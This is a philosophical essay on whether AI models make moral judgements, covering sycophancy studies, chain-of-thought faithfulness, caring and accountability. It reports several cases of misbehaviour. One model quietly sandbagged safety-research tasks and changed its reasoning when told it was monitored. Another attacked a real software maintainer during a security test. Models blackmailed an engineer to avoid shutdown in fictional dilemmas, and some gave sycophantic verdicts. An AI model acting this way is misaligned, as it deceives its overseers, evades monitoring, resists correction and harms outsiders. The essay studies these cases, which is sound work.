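But ratings may not be the main cause. Before this stage, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. On the measure they took from Cheng's work, one model, Tülu 3, scored 47.5% before training on example answers, 74.5% afterwards and 73.7% after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by an average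 of 4.2 percentage points.

Human approval may still have influenced the models indirectly, because many of the example answers were written by other AI models that had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence, and larger models may learn differently. But whether a model learned flattery from raters or from examples hardly matters to the question of whose judgement it is expressing.

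### Clearing both sides

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models side with whoever is asking. They used posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide whether the writer was at fault. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. They then gave both versions to 11 models, which could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault.

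Using both versions helps distinguish flattery from disagreement with Reddit. A model that gives more weight to family loyalty than Reddit users do, for example, would still blame one party and clear the other, whoever told the story. On average, the 11 models cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68%, the highest, for a small Llama model.

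These rates reflect more than flattery. A model that decided each story by coin toss would clear both sides 25% of the time. One that cleared 70% of writers at random would clear both sides 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), through general leniency and without favouring the user. The forced choice also prevents a model from answering that nobody was much to blame.

Another result makes me doubt that the listener explains most of the effect. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer one of the parties, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs. For a large Llama model, the rate went from 67% to 68%. The comforting language changed much more, with GPT-4o validating both parties' feelings in 29% of pairs, down from 69%. So the sympathy seems to have depended on who was asking, but the verdict more on whose version of events the model had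 read.

That is still a fault, because a fair judge who has heard only Daniel's version should wonder what the waiter would say. But it is a different fault from telling Daniel what he wants to hear. Sometimes it may not be a fault, because if the retelling leaves out the insult that started the quarrel, the model should give a different verdict. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, checked the retold stories and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

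### The same model in an app

Newer models still clear both sides fairly often, and the rate depends on how people access them. Most researchers use a developer programming interface, while the public mostly uses an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions about how to talk to people. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of Cheng's pairs to four models through both routes in spring 2026.

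| Model | Cleared both sides, developer interface | Cleared both sides, consumer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Chance variation doesn't explain the gaps. Klem and Peters tested each pair three times on the consumer versions and got the same result every time in 91% of cases. They couldn't tell which feature of the apps was responsible. They suggest that a cultural emphasis on harmony may partly explain why DeepSeek went the other way, but if so, it is odd that the company's developer interface had the highest rate of all.

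Ruth might speak more gently to Daniel than to her sister. But if she told her sister that Daniel had done wrong and told Daniel's friends that he hadn't, we would want to know which she believed. The same question arises for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the pairs where its verdict depended on whether it was answering through an app. In each of those pairs, at least one verdict was based on something other than the quarrel.

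A company can also make a model sycophantic on purpose. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a persona designed to be strongly sycophantic, which cleared both sides in 63% of the 1,591 pairs. Four of the ordinary models in Cheng's test scored higher, which is another reason to think that the score partly measures leniency or poor judgement.

### When a listener should make a difference

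Models don't always change their verdicts in the listener's favour. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a post in which researchers replaced the closing question, whether the writer was at fault, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the writer, although a sycophantic model would be expected to agree with the writer.

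A writer's confidence after a quarrel doesn't change what he did during it, so a verdict on the act that shifts against him because he is confident depends on the audience as much as one that shifts in his favour. Counting his confidence against him might be reasonable if the question were about his character, since a person who never doubts himself may be harder to live with.

Pushing back against a model's answer can also change it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 11 leading models on questions that included moral ones. How easily a model gave way to a user with an opposing opinion barely predicted how easily it gave way to one who merely challenged its answer. The effects were several times larger where the model was close to undecided, which resembles Smith's observation that other people's opinions matter to us most when we are unsure of our own. However, in the models that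 changed most, about half of the total effect came from questions they had been certain about.

A model is sometimes right to change its verdict when someone disagrees. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) studies dilemmas in which both options are defensible, and treats sycophancy as one part of how models revise their views. A model that never gave way to disagreement would be no better a judge than one that always did. If Farah's colleague pointed out that patients would start hiding their blackouts, she should take that seriously. If he only said "Are you sure?" in a disappointed voice, she might recheck her reasoning, but he would have given her no new reason to change her mind.

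A speaker can also choose kinder words for a listener without changing her verdict. A friend could tell Daniel that he had probably been nervous and wanted people to like him, and still say that what he did was cruel. *FIGS* (2026) criticises parts of Cheng's benchmark for counting warmth as sycophancy.

### The working and the explanation

A chatbot that tells Daniel he did nothing wrong might have reached a different verdict in its chain of thought. If it had concluded there that Daniel humiliated a man to amuse his friends, the reassuring answer would resemble Ruth's white lie. If it had instead begun by looking for a kind interpretation of whatever the user did, the listener would have influenced the verdict from the start.

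Writing out reasoning before answering seems to help a little. Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which does this, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3, which answers directly. DeepSeek also trained the two models differently, so the written reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

Models can give different kinds of reasons while working out a moral choice than when explaining it afterwards. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway et al., 2025) used trolley problems, in which someone has to decide which people a runaway trolley will kill. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the study gave 640 variants to more than 50 models and sorted the models' reasons into 16 types. The models relied more on duties, such as treating everyone equally, in their chains of thought, and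 more on outcomes, such as saving the most lives, in their later explanations.

MINT Research takes this as a sign that models have no stable ethical framework and adapt their justifications to the task. That may be right, but the shift alone doesn't show it. Farah may spend most of a night thinking about her promise to Owen, then tell a colleague only that children could have died. Her explanation omits most of her thinking but gives the reason that decided the matter.

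Samway and colleagues also found that advanced models gave more duty-based reasons when the groups were balanced and more outcome-based reasons when they weren't. I think this shift is more reasonable than MINT Research suggests. If two people will die whatever you do, counting lives can't help you choose, so it makes sense to look for another kind of reason.

The model's verdict, such as "turn the trolley", is in its answer. The working and the explanation offer grounds for that verdict, and either could be wrong about what those grounds were. We can check by changing the case. If the model always saves the larger group, whatever duties we add to the story, then an explanation about numbers fits the verdict better than working that was all about duty. If the choice depends on which group the story mentions first, neither text gives the real grounds. And if the model spares whichever group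 includes the user's brother, but both texts discuss only numbers, then the verdict depends on the listener and neither text mentions it.

### Whether the working is private

A model's chain of thought isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense, although it can seem to have no audience because users often can't see all of it. It consists mostly of ordinary words, and researchers read it. OpenAI reports no evidence that its model GPT-6 Astra hides coded reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Even if a model did use a code, somebody could in principle crack it, as with a secret diary.

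The more serious problem is that the working may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the considerations that the answer depends on, but nothing in the way models work guarantees that it will. A model calculates each word from all the text before it, including its own working, so the working can influence the answer without mentioning everything else that does. For example, a model could clear Daniel because he is the user, while its working mentions only his good intentions.

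Some recent research offers indirect evidence by testing whether models can change their written reasoning on request. If they can't, they are less likely to be adapting it to its readers. *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (Shivam) reports a study from early 2026, led by OpenAI, of 13 reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers gave the models instructions such as avoiding certain words in their reasoning or writing it in another style. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

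That was mildly reassuring, although a model with no control over its working could still leave things out. Findings from later in 2026 were less reassuring. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra was far better than earlier models at altering its working, and the working sometimes changed when researchers told the model they were monitoring it. OpenAI said this doesn't mean the model routinely deceives people. But if the working changes when the model is told someone is reading it, then it has an audience too, and we can't treat it as the model's equivalent of Ruth's thoughts on the bus.

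### Doubts that the user doesn't hear

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as research into AI capabilities, and that it did not tell the researchers it was doing so. The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's chain of thought. According to ITHome's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the gap almost disappeared when OpenAI left out every run in which the chain of thought expressed even a brief doubt of this kind.

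This could look like the model silently disapproving of the work, which would be an unspoken moral judgement. Some safety research involves training other models to misbehave, and a thoughtful person might well have qualms about that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks the model is "uncomfortable" with such work.

But a model can doubt whether something is right without judging it wrong, just as, for Frege, someone can entertain a thought without judging it to be true. A doubt in the model's reasoning is therefore evidence that the question came up, but not that the model answered it.

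ITHome reports that OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation but hasn't established the cause. The gap grew by half when the model had instructions to be careful, which is some evidence for this explanation. Several researchers Mowshowitz quotes give a similar account. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and safety research often resembles those requests because it is about the same dangers. The model may then hold back on anything similar, even if it is harmless.

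Caution and moral judgement can go together. A nurse who hesitates because a dose looks dangerous is being cautious for a moral reason. But her hesitation depends on the danger to the patient, and it should stop once she learns that the label was misprinted. OpenAI's comparison changed how the tasks were presented but kept their technical content the same, so it can't show whether the model was responding to harm or to words that often accompany it. The doubts also may not have caused the poor work, since the same words could have produced both.

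Researchers could compare a model's work on safety tasks that would put someone at risk with its work on harmless ones described in equally alarming words. If the work got worse only when the risk was real, it would be more plausible that the model had judged something to be wrong. On the present evidence, caution learned in training seems to explain the worse work better.

Whatever the cause, the model wasn't simply giving its listeners what they wanted, since the researchers wanted the work done well. But it kept its verdict from them and pretended to help. The AI researcher Neel Nanda, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks a well-behaved model would have told the user that it didn't want to help. Ruth also kept her verdict from Daniel, but she didn't pretend to be helping him with his impression.

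## Whether an AI must care about what it judges

A model could respond to the right facts, and give Daniel and the waiter the same verdict, without that verdict mattering to it. Ruth's verdict mattered to her. It stayed with her for ten years, and it would probably have made her reluctant to laugh at Daniel's next impression. Several philosophers think that machines lack this kind of concern and that without it their verdicts, however accurate, aren't moral judgements.

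Caring about a case is different from having a stake in it. A good judge shouldn't stand to gain or lose by the outcome, which is why a magistrate with a stake in a case has to hand it to someone else. But a good judge may need to care about getting the verdict right, or about the people it concerns. Philosophers disagree about whether such caring is a commitment, a motive, a way of treating reasons or a feeling, and a machine would need something different to meet the condition on each view.

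### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith calls the kind of calculation computers excel at "reckoning". He keeps the word "judgement" for "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and argues that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to it. In his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he says that a reckoning system manipulates representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. To judge, a system would have to distinguish things from representations of them, and the actual from the merely possible, and to care about these differences because something was at stake.

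Suppose Ruth learns that the waiter was an actor and that he and Daniel had rehearsed the scene. She would withdraw her verdict, because it was about a man's humiliation and nobody was humiliated. A language model given the same news would probably change its answer too. On Cantwell Smith's view, though, the model would only be replacing one representation with another, without caring what happened at the dinner.

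In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) objects that this standard is highly idealised. People often fail to meet it, as Cantwell Smith admits. She also points out that it assumes a particular view of ethics. A utilitarian thinks acting rightly means solving a maximisation problem, and a machine may need only good data to do that.

Her first objection is especially strong if the question is whether a machine makes moral judgements at all. A man who condemns his neighbour out of spite after three drinks is neither dispassionate nor responsible, but he has still made a moral judgement. Cantwell Smith is describing judgement at its best, so a machine could fall short of his ideal and still judge. The objection does not refute a more modest part of his view, though. It is hard to see how a system could judge that an act harms someone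 if the difference between a real person and a description of one never affected what it did.

### Judging without being moved

Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act wrong involves some motivation not to do it, which is an easier requirement to test. A machine would meet it if judging an act wrong made it less inclined to do that act, whether or not it felt anything. A chatbot that only answers questions about Daniel has no chance to show such an inclination, but a model working as an agent does.

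Depressed people are a harder case for internalism than the amoralist, whom internalists can accuse of insincerity. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a woman who has helped her ailing uncle for years because she thinks she is morally required to. Then her husband and children die in a plane crash. She still believes that she ought to help her uncle, but she is too depressed to have any motivation to do it. She knows what "ought" means and isn't trying to impress anyone, so it would be strange to say that she has lost her moral belief.

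Many internalists have therefore weakened their claim. Some say that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically healthy. Others say only that such judgements must normally motivate people in the community where someone makes them. Both versions allow that the woman still judges, but neither is easy to apply to a machine. We have some idea of what makes a person healthy, but a language model's normal condition is whatever its developers trained it to be. And if the community's motivation is enough, a chatbot might qualify just because it learned its moral words from people who were moved by them, regardless of whether anything moves the chatbot itself.

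Mele's case shows that a single failure to act on a verdict doesn't prove there was no verdict. A machine whose verdicts never affected its actions would be a permanent amoralist. Internalists would deny that it judged, and their opponents would say that it judged without caring.

### The racist and the sociopath

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules a programmer could write down. This objection is weaker against language models, which learn from examples, than against machines that follow a list of instructions.

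The other objection would apply even to a weapon that always chose the right target. Imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who kills only legitimate targets. His conduct looks faultless, but his reasons are very wrong. Now imagine a sociopath who hates nobody, but who doesn't see the fact that an act would hurt someone as any reason against it. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon would be like the sociopath.

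This goes beyond moral competence, if competence means that the verdict depends on the relevant facts. An engineer could build a weapon that held its fire whenever it detected a child, but Purves and colleagues would say that the child's presence was not the weapon's *reason* for holding fire. One common theory holds that acting for a reason takes a belief and a desire, and another that it takes seeing some fact as counting in favour of what you do. Purves and colleagues doubt that a machine could do either. Jenkins and Purves (2016) note in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that people who work on machine ethics often have the similar worry that robots will lack capacities such as empathy.

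A functionalist would ask what the weapon lacks if the child's presence makes it hold fire in every kind of setting, look for another way to complete its mission, and abandon the mission if there isn't one. The child's presence would then do much of what a reason does in a person. In his thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) compares machines with groups. We say that a company wants to enter a market and believes that a rival will fail, and many philosophers take this literally because the company has states that play the right role. But a company, unlike a machine, is made up of people with beliefs and desires of their own, so the comparison helps less than it seems to.

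The two soldiers are better examples of bad motives than of a failure to make moral judgements. The racist may judge correctly that a man is a legitimate target, and the sociopath may know that shooting a prisoner is wrong. Their motives are a good reason not to put either of them in charge of a weapon, even if both can make moral judgements.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Carissa Véliz argues in "Moral Zombies" (2021) that algorithms are moral zombies. She thinks nobody can understand what it is to inflict pain without having felt pain. For an algorithm that feels nothing, values could only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She concludes that such an algorithm can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

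It is hard to say how much experience this argument requires. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can know that torture is wrong. Véliz could answer that they know what suffering is because they have felt fear or grief. That is a fair answer, but it weakens the link between feeling and judging, because these people judge a kind of suffering they have never felt by comparing it with kinds they have. Something that had never felt anything could not make that comparison and would have to rely entirely on what others had said.

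Murdoch distinguishes two ways of knowing a moral word. A model might know what "cruel" means in the ordinary sense, apply it correctly to new cases and explain why it applies, but still lack the understanding that Ruth gained at school when other children imitated her. If so, a judge without feeling could still make a moral judgement, but a shallower one.

Caring may not require feeling either. Harry Frankfurt thought that caring about something is mainly a matter of the will. Someone who cares about a thing lets it guide her conduct and wants to go on wanting it. A nurse who is numb with tiredness but still checks a dose twice cares about her patient, although she feels little at the time. Véliz could reply that the nurse is still capable of feeling. The real disagreement is over whether something that never feels could care in this way, and the nurse's case doesn't settle that.

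Gudmunsen argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, since people competently recognise moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. One reply is that we do know other people are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check. People could recognise gold, for example, long before anyone knew what made it gold. Gudmunsen responds by limiting his argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much more uncertain. But this makes his premise harder to accept, because there are no agreed examples of non-human moral agents.

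Nobody knows whether current AI systems feel anything. If Véliz is right, nobody will know whether they can make moral judgements until that question is answered. Under the other accounts of caring, researchers can at least look for evidence in what the systems do.

### Stepping back from a goal

Jacob Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, focuses more on whether a machine can question its own goals than on whether it can feel. He thinks moral judgements are puzzling because they resemble both beliefs and desires. When we make one, we are trying to get something right, but the judgement also motivates us to act. In his view, moral judgements matter in practice because they let us step back from our motives. Whatever we want to do, we can ask whether it would be good, and the answer can change what we do.

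He applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. The reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, gives the system a goal that it didn't choose. A system that only pursues this goal can't assess whether the goal is worth pursuing. It may also have a value function, which predicts how much reward it will get. This is a little like a moral judgement, because it makes a prediction and steers action, but the system can't use it to decide which of its motives to endorse.

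The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Sparks thinks this is promising but insufficient. Even if a machine watched people long enough to be certain what they wanted, it should still be able to ask whether giving it to them would be right. For example, at various times most people have wanted others to be subservient because of their race or sex.

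The argument about reward fits a chess program better than a chatbot. Reward changes a language model during training, but the finished model normally receives none when someone asks it about Daniel. Sparks himself sees no reason to think that machines capable of moral judgement are impossible. A language model can also write "but would that be right?" in its chain of thought, but writing down the question isn't enough for reflective distance, because the answer has to be able to affect what the asker does. If Ruth asks herself whether it is right to stay on good terms with Daniel, but would do so whatever she concluded, she hasn't stepped back from her wish to keep a friend.

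### What a model says and what it does

A security incident in July 2026 led to the most direct evidence on this point. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. It called the people involved "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

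The institute then replayed the situation with a simulated internet so that nobody could be harmed, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task from each edited summary or asked it directly about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

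It took about four additions, on average, before Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked even where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. The result also depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

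This looks like weakness of will, which is fairly common in people. In a survey of professors that Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, about 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, and about 37% had eaten some at their last evening meal. People don't generally conclude from this that ethicists make no moral judgements about meat.

But a weak-willed person makes a judgement and then acts against it. In the replays, one run answered the question and another carried out the attack, so the question may have prompted a thought that never occurred in the attacking run. When models attacked, they explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did consider it, it often concluded for bad reasons that the maintainer was simulated. One reason was that the project contained a file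 of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who used an assistant would have the same file.

So perhaps Mythos 5 did act on its verdict during the task, having judged that there was nobody to hurt. A person who shoots people in a video game isn't callous. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it suspected a simulation too often for them to interpret its behaviour. Suspecting a simulation is a weaker excuse for Mythos 5, because its summary contained so much evidence that the maintainer was real.

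On either reading, the findings are stronger evidence that the model doesn't care than that it can't judge. If Ruth cared about strangers, the danger her plan posed to them would occur to her without anyone asking, even while she was busy with something else. She also wouldn't accept a flimsy reason for thinking they weren't real. Mythos 5 could usually give the right verdict when asked, but it rarely seems to have interrupted its work because of the maintainer's interests.

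Training can narrow the gap between an AI's moral verdicts and its conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which only reduced its rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%.

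Kutasov and colleagues then tried training material in which a *user* had the dilemma and the model gave advice. This was much less like the test, where the model has to act for itself, but 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice improved the model's conduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit. The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. When they left out the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

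An internalist would expect a result like this, since learning what other people ought to do changed what the model did. But the advice may instead have taught the model to play a better character, which would improve its verdicts and its conduct together without the verdicts guiding the conduct. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar dilemma may fall back on how AIs behave in the stories it was trained on, and they found that training on stories about well-behaved AIs helped too.

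The improvement also has limits. Anthropic applied these methods to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 up to May 2026, so it probably applied them to Mythos 5 too. Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team in December 2026, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. A model whose verdicts are connected to its conduct in one kind of work can therefore show almost no such connection in another.

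### Whose values they are

Suppose a future model cared, in every setting, about the people its actions affected. It would care because a company had trained it to, and someone might say its values were really the company's. Gudmunsen thinks this is the main obstacle to artificial moral agents. In his view, a moral agent has to respond to moral reasons and also be autonomous, and artificial agents don't normally meet both conditions. Those that respond well to moral reasons tend to do so by deferring to people's moral views. He allows that some designs might produce an autonomous agent, but thinks letting artificial agents evolve is more promising.

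Ruth didn't choose her values either. She hates mockery partly because her parents did. Evolution doesn't obviously make her values more her own than an AI's, since an agent that evolved to care about others had no more say in that than one a company designed to care. If people's values were their own only when they chose them without already having any, nobody's values would be their own.

Still, some ways of acquiring values do seem to stop them from being a person's own. In another of Mele's examples, a dean wants Beth, an easygoing philosopher, to work as hard as her driven colleague Ann. He has brainwashers replace Beth's values with Ann's while Beth sleeps. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and, when she thinks about this devotion, wholeheartedly approves of it. Most people would say these aren't really her values, because the brainwashers bypassed everything she already cared about.

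A language model resembles a child more than it resembles Beth, because before this training it has no settled values to override. But developers have far more control than parents. They can rewrite thousands of example answers until they all express the values they want, and can also train the model to approve of those values. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude acknowledges that training shapes Claude's endorsement of the document, so the company doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. For the same reason, a model's statement that its values are its own is poor evidence that they are.

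The model's behaviour when the framing changes is better evidence. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a different name. If Ruth objected to mockery only when people called her Ruth, we would suspect her of playing a part. Values that lapse so easily aren't yet very firmly the model's own, even if the new name led it to treat the dilemma as a story about some other AI.

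Anthropic and OpenAI ask different things of their models. In its constitution, Anthropic observes that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude will come to hold its values as an expression of who it is. It also asks Claude, for now, to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical commitments. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, alongside values such as care and minimising harm. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

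A good solicitor can serve her clients without sharing their aims, and a model could do much of what the Model Spec asks in the same way. Sparks would say that this leaves out the question of whether those aims are good. But the solicitor needs some standards of her own when her instructions don't cover a case, and OpenAI says that more capable models will need judgement in such cases. It is exploring ways to teach them why its principles matter.

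Someone who accepts oversight can still make judgements of their own. A junior doctor may be convinced that a consultant has chosen the wrong treatment and tell him so, but not secretly change the prescription. The judgement is hers and motivates her to object, although another of her commitments stops her from acting on it by herself.

Ruth's parents might have taught her to hate mockery and also to ignore waiters. She could have used the first lesson to see what was wrong with the second, and begun to notice people her parents had ignored. A model would have a better claim to call its values its own if it could similarly use one part of its training to correct another, and if the correction showed in its work when nobody had asked for its opinion.

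## Whether an AI can answer for its moral claims

A junior doctor who tells a consultant he has chosen the wrong treatment should expect him to ask why. If she can't say, or drops the objection as soon as he frowns, he may doubt that she meant it. The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that facing such questions is part of making any claim. If he is right, an AI that can't answer for its verdicts makes no moral claims, however sensible its sentences are.

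### Nadia's car

Nadia is selling her car. The gearbox slips when the engine gets hot, so she plans to keep the test drives short. Her friend Tom tells her this is dishonest.

On Brandom's account in *Making It Explicit* (1994), Tom has committed himself to his claim and to whatever follows from it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) illustrates this with one of Brandom's examples. Anyone who says that an object is pure copper ought to agree that it conducts electricity and deny that it is pure aluminium. Similarly, Tom can't go on to say that Nadia is being open with her buyer. His claim also commits him to acting in certain ways. If he cheerfully writes "drives perfectly" in her advert, she may wonder whether he knows what "dishonest" means. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but, not grasping what the words mean, doesn't grab his favourite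 toy and run.

Tom also presents himself as entitled to his claim, which means having good enough reasons for it. This allows other people to rely on it. In an example from *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (Heinrichs and Knell, 2021), Alice tells Bob that it will rain, and Bob tells Carol that they should cancel the barbecue. If Carol asks how he knows, he can refer her to Alice. Nadia can likewise pass Tom's verdict on to her husband and send him to Tom with any objections.

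Suppose Nadia protests that she will never say the gearbox is fine. Tom must now give her a reason, and he replies that she is keeping the drives short so that the buyer won't find out. She explains that the buyer is a mechanic who has read the garage's report and wants the car for parts, and that she is keeping the drives short in case the gearbox fails on the road. Tom's reason no longer holds, so he must find a better one or withdraw what he said.

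Brandom uses "scorekeeping" to describe how people in a conversation keep track of what each of them is committed and entitled to. Nobody can settle their own commitments and entitlements alone. For example, a man has the standing of a good chess player only if the people he recognises as good players regard him as one, whatever he thinks of himself.

Now suppose that Nadia describes her plan to a chatbot, and it replies that the plan is dishonest.

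| What Tom owes | What a chatbot does |
| --- | --- |
| To accept what follows from his claim | It can usually spell out what follows, but it may not act accordingly. |
| To have good enough reasons | It gives reasons, which may not be the ones that led to the verdict. |
| To let others rely on the claim and bring their doubts to him | Nadia's husband can ask it too, but he may get a different verdict. |
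| To answer objections | It answers at once, and often well. |
| To withdraw if his reasons fail | It can, but it may also give way when Nadia merely sounds annoyed. |
| To stand by the claim next week | It can't if it has no record of the conversation. |

The chatbot can go through most of the steps of answering for a moral claim in a single conversation. It is worse at sticking to the claim, and it may never have committed itself to anything.

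### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady think that it hasn't. Their argument runs as follows.

1. To assert something is to perform an action, in which the speaker takes responsibility for defending a claim.
2. Only something that can bear responsibility for its actions can do this.
3. Machines can't bear responsibility for what they do.
4. So machines don't assert anything, and their outputs alone give nobody a reason to believe or do anything.
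5. Their outputs can therefore justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

They call the missing responsibility a testimony gap. They think people rarely notice it because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before others rely on it.

The first premise depends on a theory like Brandom's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates normative accounts of assertion, which make norms essential to it, from descriptive ones. If asserting is just expressing a belief, for example, the main question is whether chatbots have beliefs, and responsibility may be irrelevant.

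Sparrow and Flenady's own argument for the third premise is that we can hold something responsible only if it could conceivably feel remorse, and that we learn to tell remorse from mere irritation by people's faces and voices. Something that looks like a filing cabinet gives us no such cues. They admit that this is controversial, but their larger argument needs only the widely held view that machines aren't full moral agents.

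They also say that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but couldn't stop at a red light, or be held responsible for failing to stop. The point about responsibility still holds, but the one about stopping is out of date, since driverless cars stop at red lights and language models now work as agents.

The fourth step goes too far if it means that a machine's output can't even be evidence. Brandom discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes no claim, but if it is reliable, anyone who hears it can infer that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and say that whoever draws the inference is responsible for it.

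A chatbot can also offer arguments, which a parrot can't. Suppose Nadia finds an unsigned note on her windscreen that says, "Would you mind if the person who sold you this car had done the same?" Nobody answers for the note, and for all she knows a child copied it out of a book. It can still show her a reason to change her plan, because she can think about the question herself. A chatbot's argument can do the same. She needs someone to answer for a claim mainly when she can't check it, such as a chatbot's claim that the law requires her to disclose the fault. So the testimony gap is a better objection to accepting a machine's moral verdict on trust than to learning from its reasons.

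When people have to rely on a machine, somebody must vouch for it. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a suitable person may do so without understanding how it works, if she has watched it perform reliably and her colleagues trust her judgement. But if someone challenges her, "the machine said so" is an excuse, not a justification. It may also be unfair to hold her responsible for claims she could not check.

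### Tools, players and airport announcements

Heinrichs and Knell also start from Brandom and conclude that current AI systems are sophisticated tools that can't undertake commitments. When software detects a disease, it gives the doctor evidence, as a stethoscope would, but she still has to defend the diagnosis. They don't think this has to be true of all future machines, but they admit that nobody knows exactly what a machine would have to show to count as undertaking commitments.

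Heinrichs and Knell's contrast between a bookseller and systems such as Amazon's book recommendations is also out of date. They pointed out that a customer can ask a bookseller why she suggested a novel and then tell her what he thought of it, but people can now do that with a chatbot too. They also report that Brandom himself considers the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, quite appropriate. They are more sceptical, because much conversation is small talk and politeness rather than an exchange of reasons.

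Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to reach a conclusion more favourable to AI. He argues that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent AI systems from being rational agents, and that a system qualifies if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. He seems right about complexity, since Nadia can argue with Tom without being able to inspect the workings of his brain.

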